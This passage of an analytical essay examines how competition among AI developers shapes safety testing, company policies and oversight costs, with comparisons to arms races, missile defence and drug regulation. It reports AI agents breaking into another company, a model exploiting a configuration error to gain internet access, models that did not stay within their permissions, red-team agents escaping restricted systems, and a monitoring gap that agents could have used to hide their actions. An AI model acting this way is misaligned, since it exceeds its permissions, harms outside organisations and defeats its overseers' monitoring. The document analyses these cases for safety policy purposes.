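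In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt included a sentence describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the model chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. That sentence had a larger effect than the model's position in the race and reversed the effect of position. Games like these are useful for finding out how a particular model reacts to a particular prompt, but they are poor evidence about what a company's managers would do, and much weaker evidence than the experiment with people.

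### How long companies test

In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. A company in a close race would likely do this, because each week of testing before release reduces its lead. But the claim comes from press reports rather than company records.

A shorter review can also involve more work. If ten testers spend 26 weeks on one model and 100 testers spend 4 weeks on the next, the first model gets 260 weeks of work and the second gets 400. Business Standard reports that companies increasingly test throughout development, which may reduce the time they need at the end. But extra staff can't shorten a test that has to follow an agent through weeks of work.

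Anthropic has published more about its testing than most companies, and its record is mixed. Its first safety policy, from 2023, called for a full round of tests at least every three months. In October 2024 the company extended this to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had made its teams test often instead of thoroughly. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests left out basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability.

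The same revision dropped two numerical rules, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One set aside 1 percent of computation for drawing out a model's abilities, and the other required a sixfold safety buffer between tested models and the danger threshold. Anthropic replaced both with more general requirements because specific methods become outdated and the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise buffer. Both reasons are plausible, and Davidson and colleagues' survey of post-training enhancements supports the first. But an auditor can check a fixed share of computation much more easily than a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers.

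Nobody outside the companies can tell whether testing has kept up with spending on capability, because there are no audited safety budgets and no consistent records of testing time. For each model, an outsider would need to know when the release version was ready, when it came out, and how much staff time and computation went into testing it. The budget would also have to separate safety work from work the company would do anyway, such as making a product more reliable. About once a year, Anthropic now commissions an outside review of whether it follows its policy, but the review covers procedures rather than results.

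Even complete records of the time and money spent on tests would not show whether the tests were any good, because a company could keep its testing time constant while its tests became less useful. In November 2026, Business Standard reported on an Anthropic paper arguing that single-prompt tests can miss harm that develops over a conversation. In one example, a user works through a romance scam step by step while claiming to help a widowed relative find a partner, and no single question looks dangerous.

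### Policies that depend on rivals

Companies' written policies are better documented than their testing, and two of the most important now refer to what competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could cause severe harm. When it announced the current version in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, determine that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

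Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this clause. The clause resembles the strategy of copying an opponent's last move, with limits on how far OpenAI can follow. Two companies with the same clause would both keep their safeguards until a third company released something dangerous. The condition about overall risk would then be easiest to meet when the third company had behaved worst, because a second source of dangerous help adds little to the total risk if anyone who wants that help can already get it. But the clause makes OpenAI's conduct easier to check, because the company has to announce any adjustment.

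Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. The commitment did not depend on what anyone else did. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a policy that separates the company's own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update so far.

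Anthropic's explanation closely matches the argument that competition makes oversight fall behind. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the commitment because of what it expected rivals to do, which is how a race can begin in models where both racing and restraint are stable outcomes.

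The July 2026 version of the policy lists the situations in which competitors' behaviour triggers a commitment. The first two apply to "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these by a threshold for automating AI research, which Cotra thinks the company has already crossed.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, until the lead is no longer significant |
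| All competitors at this level can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their reduction of risk, with delays if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic may choose to |

The last row is not in Anthropic's list but follows from what the list leaves out. It describes the situation in which models of a close race predict the most danger. In the first row, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead allows the leader to be safer. The second row is a form of conditional cooperation, but it requires strong evidence about every competitor at that level. If Anthropic had four such competitors and an independent 80 percent chance of getting that evidence for each, it would have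 only a 41 percent chance of getting it for all four.

The change shows that competition affected Anthropic's promises, as the company itself says, but not that Anthropic does less safety work. The February revision also introduced public safety goals and reports on risk every three to six months. An April update let the trust that helps oversee Anthropic request outside reviews of those reports, and another clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Because companies can act more carefully than they promised, or break their promises, their actions later in 2026 are better evidence than their written commitments.

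### The pauses of 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to safer systems first, and some work on the Astra model was still waiting to move in mid-August.

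A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research systems during the pause. Some succeeded, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on October 1. The exercise also uncovered a flaw in widely used data-compression software, so other companies benefited too.

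*The Wall Street Journal* reported in September, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. Anthropic said in an August post that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

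These decisions contradict the simplest model, in which a developer that values its lead never makes sacrifices for safety. If OpenAI's two pauses delayed all of its work by their full length, it lost 25 days, or about a fifth of the four months by which the best open models trail the best closed ones. The actual delay was probably shorter, because smaller-scale research continued during at least the first pause.

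OpenAI also published an unusually precise estimate that its expanded monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computation being monitored. The system reads a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more expensive AI investigators. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. With that 20 percent overhead, a developer that had to monitor all of its computation and had no other oversight costs would complete 8.3 capability steps on a budget that would otherwise buy 10. It would be at a disadvantage against a rival that doesn't monitor, but a much smaller one than in the earlier example, where oversight cost more than the capability step.

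The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found gaps in this monitoring during a pilot review earlier that year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on October 22.

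### Why the companies stopped

Foresight explains part of OpenAI's behaviour. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it extended monitoring to all uses of the model with tools. It did this before releasing the model, which is how a system of thresholds should work. The shelved release is stronger evidence of foresight, because a company gives up revenue when it withholds a finished product, and the reported reason was a test result rather than an accident.

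The timing of the pauses, however, suggests that they were mainly responses to incidents. OpenAI had reported in July that a new model kept trying when it met a restriction, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its restricted environment, whereas earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. Yet before August the company did not monitor every training run in which a model could use tools, because it had concentrated on the runs it considered most dangerous, and it greatly expanded monitoring only after the break-in. The September pause also followed a model's unauthorised access to the internet. Even the decision to shelve a release came soon after these incidents, which may have made managers take a bad test result more seriously than they would have a year earlier.

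Legal exposure probably mattered too, but there is little direct evidence of it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework relating its safety practices to California's law on advanced AI and to the European Union's code of practice. Those duties existed before July and did not by themselves lead to a pause. A break-in at another company adds a victim who can complain, sue or stop buying. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of them could be customers, which also gives OpenAI a reason to protect its reputation.

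All of these explanations fit the earlier condition that a developer pays for oversight when it would lose more by skipping it. An agent that escapes during training can damage its developer's own systems, and one that attacks another company brings investigations and lost trust. The break-in could have changed OpenAI's behaviour without changing its values, by showing its managers that more of the harm would fall on OpenAI than they had thought. If that is right, companies will stop for dangers that have already embarrassed them and remain less careful about rare catastrophes, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts.

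Two pauses of two weeks or less are too short to show whether rivals would pause in response. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's push to go faster, although Meta announced a delay of its own a month later. METR also has evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, which does not suggest a general slowdown. OpenAI resumed training when it considered its own systems secure enough, without making this conditional on anyone else's restraint, and it has since produced GPT-6.2 Astra. Each company seems to have stopped for its own reasons. Fudenberg and Koh describe a stronger form of pacing, in which each firm holds back because the other does. The pauses so far give no reason to expect a company to pause for longer while a rival continues. Amodei's call for coordinated pacing addresses this problem.

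### Safeguards that differ a hundredfold

If competition pushed every company down to the same minimum, their safeguards should be about equally weak. In Polborn's model, for example, every player ends up with the same level of restriction. The research organisation FAR.AI compared four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably defeat each model's safeguards and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

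| Model | Developer | Estimated cost to defeat its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | Under $300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Over $14,200, without success |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Over $14,200, without success |

FAR.AI estimates that the full spread between companies' safeguards is more than a hundredfold. Companies with stronger safeguards compete for many of the same customers as companies with weaker ones, so competition has not forced them all down to the same level. This is most likely because companies lose little ground by adding these safeguards. Protections against dangerous requests can run alongside a product without delaying the next model, and business customers may value them. Safety work that delays a release shrinks a company's lead, and FAR.AI's comparison doesn't measure that kind of work.

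The figures also don't show what the safeguards cost to build, or whether Anthropic and OpenAI would have built stronger ones without competitors. They come from one set of attacks in the summer of 2026, and companies can change their safeguards quickly. They don't show that the two stronger models are safe, either. An organised group could afford far more than $14,200, so a failure to break in at that price doesn't show that determined attackers would fail.

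Strong safeguards at two companies also protect everyone else less than the table suggests, because an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. If all four models could give equally useful help, the price of that help would be under $300, however much Anthropic and OpenAI spent. Doubling the strength of the best safeguards would not change that price, but raising the two weakest to the level of the others would increase it at least 47-fold. Stronger safeguards matter most when the models behind them can do something dangerous that models with weaker safeguards can't. That protection ends once a rival with weak safeguards catches up, even if the careful companies haven't relaxed their own.

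## Arms races and missile defence as tests of the argument

AI companies have competed at the frontier for only a few years, but states have been in arms races for much longer. The build-up of European armies before 1914 tests whether rivals react to each other's spending. Missile defence tests what happens when an advance is much cheaper than protection against it, because for decades a new nuclear missile cost far less than the interceptors needed to stop it.

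### Richardson's two equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. In his model, two sides have arms levels *x* and *y*, which change over time as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *k* · *y* − *a* · *x* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *l* · *x* − *b* · *y* + *h*

The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, while *a* and *b* measure how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back. The constants *g* and *h* represent grievances, which push a side to arm regardless of what the other does. They are negative if the sides feel goodwill.

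If the first side permanently adds one unit of arms, the second side builds until the extra burden balances the extra fear, which happens after *l*/*b* units. The first side then adds *k*/*a* units for each unit the second side added, so one round of reactions turns one unit into *kl*/(*ab*) units. The race settles if *kl* is less than *ab*, because each round is then smaller than the last, and grows without limit if *kl* is greater.

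The equations give the same condition. Distances from the balance point grow or shrink as exp(λ*t*), where

λ² + (*a* + *b*)λ + (*ab* − *kl*) = 0

The two roots are real, with sum −(*a* + *b*) and product *ab* − *kl*. If *ab* is greater than *kl*, both roots are negative and any disturbance dies out, but if *kl* is greater, one root is positive and the disturbance grows.

The arms race is stable if *a* and *b* are 1 per year, *k* and *l* are 0.5, and both grievances are 10. Without a rival, each side would settle at 10 units of arms. With a rival, each adds 5 in response to the other's 10, then 2.5 in response to that 5, and so on, until both level off at 20. If *k* and *l* are 1.5 instead, both sides keep arming without limit. Starting from 10 units each, they reach about 62 after two years and 345 after five.

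Two sides that wish each other well can still end up in a runaway race. If *k* and *l* are 1.5 and *g* and *h* are −10, arms stay constant at 20 each. If both sides start slightly below that level, they disarm, and if both start slightly above it, they race.

Cheaper weapons make a race less stable in this model. If a new technology halved the burden of arms in the stable case, *a* and *b* would fall to 0.5, *ab* would equal *kl*, and spending would rise without limit. This supports the worry about cheap capability gains, although the model has no equivalent of oversight.

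Slow reactions can also upset a stable race, as Faria and Martynyuk (2026) show in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*. In their version, each side responds to arms levels as they were some time ago. By their formula, the stable case above stops settling once the delay exceeds about 1.05 years. Both sides then overcorrect and take turns leading by ever wider margins. Fudenberg and Koh also found delay dangerous, but in their case because it lets a rival cheat unnoticed.

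### The fit to spending before 1914

Richardson tested his model on the defence budgets of two alliances, France with Russia and Germany with Austria-Hungary. He assumed the alliances reacted alike, so that *k* = *l* and *a* = *b*, and added his two equations together. The yearly increase in total spending should then rise in a straight line with the total. His data are reproduced in *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, and the last column below uses the notes' estimates of the line's slope and starting point.

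| Period | Average total spending, £ million | Actual increase, £ million | Increase on Richardson's line, £ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909–10 | 202.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 1910–11 | 209.9 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| 1911–12 | 226.8 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| 1912–13 | 263.9 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

Richardson called the fit "marvelously good". The slope of the line, which equals *k* − *a*, is about 0.73 per year, so the arms race was a runaway. The line reaches zero at about £195 million, which Richardson took to be the amount of arms that goodwill between the alliances could have offset. The alliances spent £199 million in 1909, just above the threshold for a runaway race.

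But four points on a line are weak evidence, because anything that makes spending grow exponentially would produce the same line. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains that the growth could come from the arms industry lobbying at home or from both sides responding to a third country.

Adding the alliances' spending together also hides who reacted to whom. Between 1909 and 1911, France and Russia raised their combined spending by 11 percent, while Germany's fell slightly. Germany then raised its spending by 40 percent in 1913 alone. The equations describe smooth reactions, but the German government seems to have ignored its rivals for a while and then changed its mind.

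The historian David Stevenson (2016) explains the change in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*. Russia recovered from its defeat by Japan and reorganised its army in 1910 so that it could mobilise faster. After a diplomatic crisis over Morocco in 1911, Germany gave its army priority over its navy. The First Balkan War led to another German army law in 1913, and France responded by extending military service from two years to three. Stevenson finds that action and reaction fit these events better than new technology or domestic politics do, but he thinks they explain little by themselves because they do not account for how the spiral began. Crises did much to start it, as incidents did much to prompt the AI companies' pauses in 2026.

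Later tests have not found a dependable law either. Smith concludes that there is limited evidence that military spending over time follows stable equations like Richardson's. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. The model is also vague enough that researchers can keep changing how they measure arms until the results suit them. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) shows that adding chance or making adjustment gradual changes the model's stability.

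Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Rivals do sometimes match each other, as the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment did, but the equations leave out the possibility that governments or companies will see where the race is going and agree to stop.

### Cheap warheads and expensive interceptors

The cost-exchange ratio is the attacker's cost of getting one more warhead through a missile defence, divided by the defender's cost of offsetting that warhead. A ratio below 1 favours the attacker. The oversight cost ratio has the cost of protection in the numerator instead, so expensive oversight corresponds to a low cost-exchange ratio.

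One new warhead can require many new interceptors because the attacker chooses where it goes. The defender may not know the target until the warhead appears on radar a few hundred miles away, which is too late to move a short-range interceptor from another city. If the defender protects 20 cities and wants each to be able to stop one more warhead, it needs 20 more interceptors. If it fires two at each warhead in case one misses, it needs 40. Even if an interceptor costs the same as a warhead, the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's is then 1/40, or 0.025.

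Decoys increase the number of interceptors a defence needs. Nike-X, an American missile defence programme of the 1960s, relied on a very fast short-range interceptor called Sprint, which launched only after the atmosphere had slowed the decoys and revealed the real warheads. One US Army study considered an attack in which the Soviet Union aimed two missiles at each target, each carrying a warhead and nine convincing decoys. Firing two Sprints at each of the 20 objects would take 40 Sprints per target. The Army still concluded that the system would save many lives at a reasonable price.

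Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general working in the Pentagon, noticed that the study assumed the Soviet Union would keep its original targets after seeing the American defences. Soviet planners could instead attack undefended cities, or shift missiles from minor targets to major ones and overwhelm the defences there. Either change would cost them nothing, and the Americans would not know which to expect.

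### Prim–Read theory and Kent's study

Robert Prim and Thornton Read of Bell Labs worked out in 1957 how to place interceptors without guessing the enemy's plan. The defender spreads them so that the attacker gets about the same return from each warhead at every defended target, and therefore gains little by switching targets.

Suppose three cities are worth 12, 6 and 2 units, and every interceptor stops one warhead. If the defender puts five interceptors at the largest city, two at the next and none at the smallest, the attacker needs six, three and one warheads to destroy them. Each warhead then destroys an average of 2 units at any of the three cities, so 5 warheads can destroy at most 10 units.

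If the attacker doubles its force to 10 warheads, it can destroy all three cities. To keep the damage to 10 units, the defender must halve the return on each warhead. This takes 17 interceptors (11, 5 and 1 at the three cities), up from 7. The defender therefore needs 10 extra interceptors to offset 5 extra warheads. At equal prices, the cost-exchange ratio is 0.5, even though the defender has placed its interceptors as well as possible and none of them misses.

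Kent applied this method to Nike-X and found that, to save 90 percent of the American population, the United States would have had to spend about $1.70 for every dollar the Soviet Union spent on missiles. With a more realistic exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble, the figure rose to $6. Another estimate was $20. These figures imply cost-exchange ratios of about 0.59, 0.17 and 0.05. They vary too widely for any of them to be treated as a measurement, but in every case the attacker had the advantage.

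Saving a smaller share of the population cost less but was hard to defend in public. When Kent showed that 70 percent could survive, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara replied that critics would say the plan meant 60 million dead.

Kent also led a year-long Pentagon study that compared missile defence with other ways to limit damage, including fallout shelters, bomber defences, hunting submarines and striking Soviet missiles on the ground. According to his RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (Kent, 2008), the study's main conclusion was that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack for less money. He adds that his team let the simulated Soviet attack adjust to whatever defences the United States bought, because a fixed attack would have made those defences look better than they were.

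A later calculation in the memoir shows how much depends on information. In 1991, Kent estimated how far a limited Soviet defence would weaken an American attack of 1,000 warheads on 1,000 targets. The defence had 200 interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of hitting.

| Situation | Share of the targets' value the defence saves |
|---|---|
| Warheads only | 14% |
| 20 warheads replaced by 400 decoys | 11% |
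| 20 warheads replaced by 800 decoys | Just under 9% |
| No decoys, and the defender knows where each warhead is going | About 32% |

An attacker that gives up 2 percent of its warheads for decoys cuts the defence's benefit by a fifth or more. If the defender knows the warheads' targets, that benefit more than doubles with the same number of interceptors. Similarly, an AI developer with a fixed number of skilled testers gains a lot if it can tell which few of its model's abilities are the most dangerous.

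### From a losing ratio to a treaty

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each side two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, far too few to protect a country. On the same day, they agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side used satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1991, they signed START I, which reduced their long-range nuclear weapons and added inspections on the ground.

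Kent's results were one influence on this outcome. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, the defence analyst William Kaufmann recalled that the cost in Kent's study kept rising as Kent tried to defend against more Soviet warheads. McNamara argued that building a defence would only accelerate the arms race, since each side would keep responding to the other's additions at great expense. Kent makes a larger claim in his memoir, that the study laid the conceptual foundation for two-sided arms control. He had reason to overstate his own influence, but Kaufmann's account supports at least the link to McNamara.

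The ratio alone can't explain the treaty, because both governments wanted a missile defence even though they knew it was a bad bargain. The Johnson administration announced a limited defence called Sentinel in 1967, three years after Kent's study began, and presented it mainly as protection against China. When McNamara put his case against missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that same year, Kosygin rejected it and defended missile defence as a way to save lives.

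Doubts about whether the technology would work also had an influence. A high-altitude nuclear explosion could blind the defender's radar over hundreds of miles, and the warheads that followed would appear too late for the long-range interceptors of an earlier system, Nike Zeus. Sentinel's successor, Safeguard, also faced political opposition, and in 1969 the US Senate came within one vote of blocking it. By 1972, the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers of missiles, which made a freeze more acceptable to it, and satellites had made it possible to verify one.

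The cost ratio was already clear in the mid-1960s, so it explains why the treaty came in 1972 less well than these later changes do. It better explains why giving up a national defence was a small sacrifice. The United States finished its only Safeguard site in 1975 and closed it within months, although the treaty allowed it to keep the site.

The agreements also left much of the race untouched. The 1972 freeze limited launchers but not warheads, and both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. This made defence even more expensive and let the number of warheads keep growing. The two sides stopped their losing race to defend whole countries, but they kept building up offensive weapons for almost two decades before agreeing to large cuts. In 2001, the United States decided to withdraw from the ABM Treaty.

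### Nitze's test

Paul Nitze, President Reagan's chief arms-control negotiator, turned the cost-exchange ratio into a condition for building missile defences. Reagan had proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on defences that would include weapons in space. In a speech in February 1985, Nitze said that such a defence would have to work, survive an attack and be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding to the defence had to cost less than adding the missiles to defeat it. Otherwise, he said, "we are not about to deploy them". Congress later wrote these conditions into law.

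If the attacker must spend $2 to cancel an extra $1 of defence, it loses by continuing and has a reason to negotiate. If it can do so for 50 cents, new defences give it a reason to build more missiles. Nitze's test therefore measured a defence by its effect on the rival's choices, not by the number of lives it might save.

A marginal test ignores the initial cost of building the system, which could be too high even if each extra interceptor were cheap. The test also matters much less for limited threats. Nobody adds missiles in response to a defence against an accidental launch, so such a defence can be worth buying even if a superpower could overwhelm it cheaply. Much AI oversight is similar. For example, a monitor that catches an agent deleting the wrong files is useful even if a determined attacker could get past it.

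The Strategic Defense Initiative's technologies were not ready when the Cold War ended, so nobody learned whether a defence that passed Nitze's test would have persuaded a rival to stop building missiles.

### Attack and defence in computer security

The attacker's advantage in missile defence came partly from geography and physics, so it need not hold elsewhere. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker and a defender who both use AI in computer security, and finds that either can have the advantage, depending on how well the defender combines what it knows.

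The defender has *N* attack surfaces, which are the places an intruder might get in, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. Bono compares how much one more unit of attacking AI raises the chance of a break-in with how much one more unit of defending AI lowers it. Before either side has invested, the ratio is

*R* = α · *N*^ρ / (δ · *s* · (1 + γ(*N* − 1)))

A ratio above 1 favours the attacker. α is the strength of attacking AI, δ is the effectiveness of defending AI, and *s* is the defender's capacity to process warning signals. The exponent ρ is 1 if the defender has to divide that capacity among all its surfaces and 0 if the capacity grows with their number. The most important variable, γ, measures how much a warning on one surface helps the defender spot attacks on the others, from 0 (no help) to 1 (full help).

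The table uses invented values: α is 0.5, δ · *s* is 1, and ρ is 1.

| Attack surfaces | No shared signals (γ = 0) | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | Full sharing (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

A defender with 100 surfaces and no shared signals is in much the same position as a country defending 100 cities with short-range interceptors, but the number of surfaces stops mattering when signals are fully shared.

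The ratio also changes as the defender invests. Attackers study defences and learn to evade them. A larger defence gives them more to gain from adapting, so each extra unit of defence adds less protection than the one before. Suppose attackers can wear away defences at a modest initial rate of 10 percent for each unit they invest. In the example with one surface, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 1.1 once the defender has invested one unit. The defender is still safer than before it invested, but the next unit of attack now has a larger effect than the next unit of defence.

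Bono argues that companies are likely to spend too much on private defences and too little on sharing signals. Strengthening its own defences partly sends attackers to someone else, and sharing a warning helps everyone but gives the company only part of the benefit. He bases this on general economic reasoning, not on his equations. The model also contains no measured costs, and *R* compares units of effort, not dollars, so a company can't use the model to tell whether it is winning. The model does show that a bad ratio can result from how defenders are organised. If AI developers shared the weaknesses they found in their models, each could use the others' discoveries, and oversight would take less effort for the same protection.

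### When the dangerous system is the developer's own

An AI developer built the system it oversees, so it can train the system to be easier to monitor, limit its tools or keep it off the market. A missile defender has no such control over a rival's weapons. Oversight therefore need not be as expensive as missile defence, especially when the danger comes from ordinary mistakes. The comparison is closer when people attack the safeguards, or if a model were to hide its abilities. Kent's warning about the last move applies in those cases, because safeguards tested only against known methods of attack will look stronger than they are.

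Oversight also does not provoke rivals as missile defence did. A country that could stop most incoming missiles would have weakened its rival's ability to retaliate, so the rival had a reason to build more missiles. A company that monitors its own models does not threaten its rival, and if an accident would harm both companies, the rival benefits from the monitoring. The risk is that the rival relies on this protection instead of monitoring its own models.

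Nitze's threshold, that adding defences must cost less than adding the missiles to overcome them, does not apply to AI oversight. Cheap interceptors could discourage an attacker because each one cancels a warhead. Oversight does not cancel a rival's capability gain, so the rival does not have to stop, however cheap oversight becomes relative to such gains.

The ABM Treaty would be a poor model for AI. The two governments gave up defence, the expensive activity, and relied on the threat of retaliation to prevent an attack. If AI companies gave up expensive oversight in the same way, nothing would replace it. The limits on missiles and warheads are a better parallel because they restrained the cheap activity, but they took much longer to agree. START I came 27 years after Kent's study began. Leading AI companies are only a few months apart in capability, and their models may change greatly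 in far less than 27 years.

The arms race does offer one lesson for AI, which is that rivals who can see each other's weapons can agree to limit them, even when one more weapon is cheap. Fudenberg and Koh's model leads to the same conclusion about visible progress. But the Cold War agreements involved two governments counting missile silos from space. AI involves several companies, and the things worth counting are harder to see. A satellite can photograph a large data centre, but it can't detect a company giving an existing model better tools, which is one of the cheapest capability gains.

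## Drugs, aircraft and cars: commercial rivalry under safety rules

A government can make rival companies test their products, whereas no higher authority could make the United States and the Soviet Union limit their missiles. Makers of drugs, aircraft and cars compete, and they could often save time or money by testing less. Governments have imposed safety rules on all three industries, usually after many people had died.

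Askell and colleagues explain that outside pressure on companies to make safe products comes from customers, courts and regulators, who all need information. Customers pay extra only for safety they can recognise, victims have to show what harmed them, and regulators who misjudge a danger will be too strict or too lenient. The availability of this information differed greatly between the drug, aircraft and car industries.

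### Drugs: proof before sale

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and the company flavoured it with raspberry. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the company's laboratory approved the mixture's appearance, taste and fragrance. Nobody tested whether it was poisonous, and more than 100 people died, many of them children.

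Testing the mixture on a few animals would have cost very little, but US law did not require companies to test for toxicity before sale, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*. The company may have been careless rather than rushed, so the case is weak evidence about competition, but it does show that a company can skip even a cheap test.

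The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority over drug safety at the time. It could seize the bottles only because the company had called the product an elixir, a name reserved for drugs that contain alcohol. Inspectors recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. If the recovered gallons had been as deadly as the others, they would have killed roughly 4,000 more people, which matches The Scientist's figure for the lives the seizure may have saved.

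The company paid a fine of $16,800 for mislabelling. By October 1938 the victims' families had collected more than $150,000 in damages, according to a *Time* report quoted in WorldHistory.us' *Origin of U.S. Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. That is about $1,400 per death, although more payments may have followed. A company expecting to pay so little would have had a weak financial reason to look for rare dangers.

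A bill to reform the drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), its supporters and opponents had settled most of their differences by 1937, but Congress passed it only after the deaths. From 1938, companies had to show that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress also made companies prove that their drugs worked. Companies now had to wait for the FDA's approval, whereas before they could start selling if the FDA did not object in time.

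A new drug typically spends six to eight years in human trials. Estimates of the cost of bringing one to market range from under $1 billion to more than $2 billion, depending largely on how researchers count failed drugs and the cost of tying up money for years. The company pays for the trials and tries to recover the money through the drug's price.

Besides the outside pressure that Askell and colleagues emphasise, two features of the drug industry make these costs easier to accept. Every rival needs trials of its own, so no company can get ahead by skipping them. Patents also stop rivals from copying a drug while its owner tests it. A company that spends 10 years of a 20-year patent on development still has 10 years of protected sales. By contrast, several rivals would probably overtake a leading AI developer that held back a model for even one year.

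### The cost of waiting for a good drug

Slow approval also causes deaths, because patients die while a useful drug is still in trials. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs, and that patients had lost more from this than they had gained from better testing. His critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and had also fallen in other countries. It is still uncertain how much of the decline the law caused, but slow approval would cause some deaths even if Peltzman's figures were wrong.

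Suppose a new drug would save 2,000 lives a year if it is safe, but has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous and killing 50,000 people before anyone notices. Trials that reliably reveal the danger prevent an expected 5,000 deaths. If they take three years, the delay leads to an expected 5,400 deaths (90 percent of the 6,000 people a safe drug would have saved). If they take two years, the expected deaths from the delay fall to 3,600 and testing is worthwhile.

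A drug regulator has a reason to err towards delay, because people can identify the victims of a bad drug it approved but rarely know who would have survived if it had approved a good one sooner. Faster reviews can reduce the harm from delay without weakening the tests. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that the FDA uses to hire more reviewers, and review times have fallen considerably.

The same trade-off applies to AI that could speed up medical research. However, the worst AI disaster could be far larger than any caused by a single drug, which would justify a longer wait. It would also be much harder to estimate, because AI regulators lack the decades of trial results that drug regulators can learn from.

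### Aircraft: certification and shared lessons

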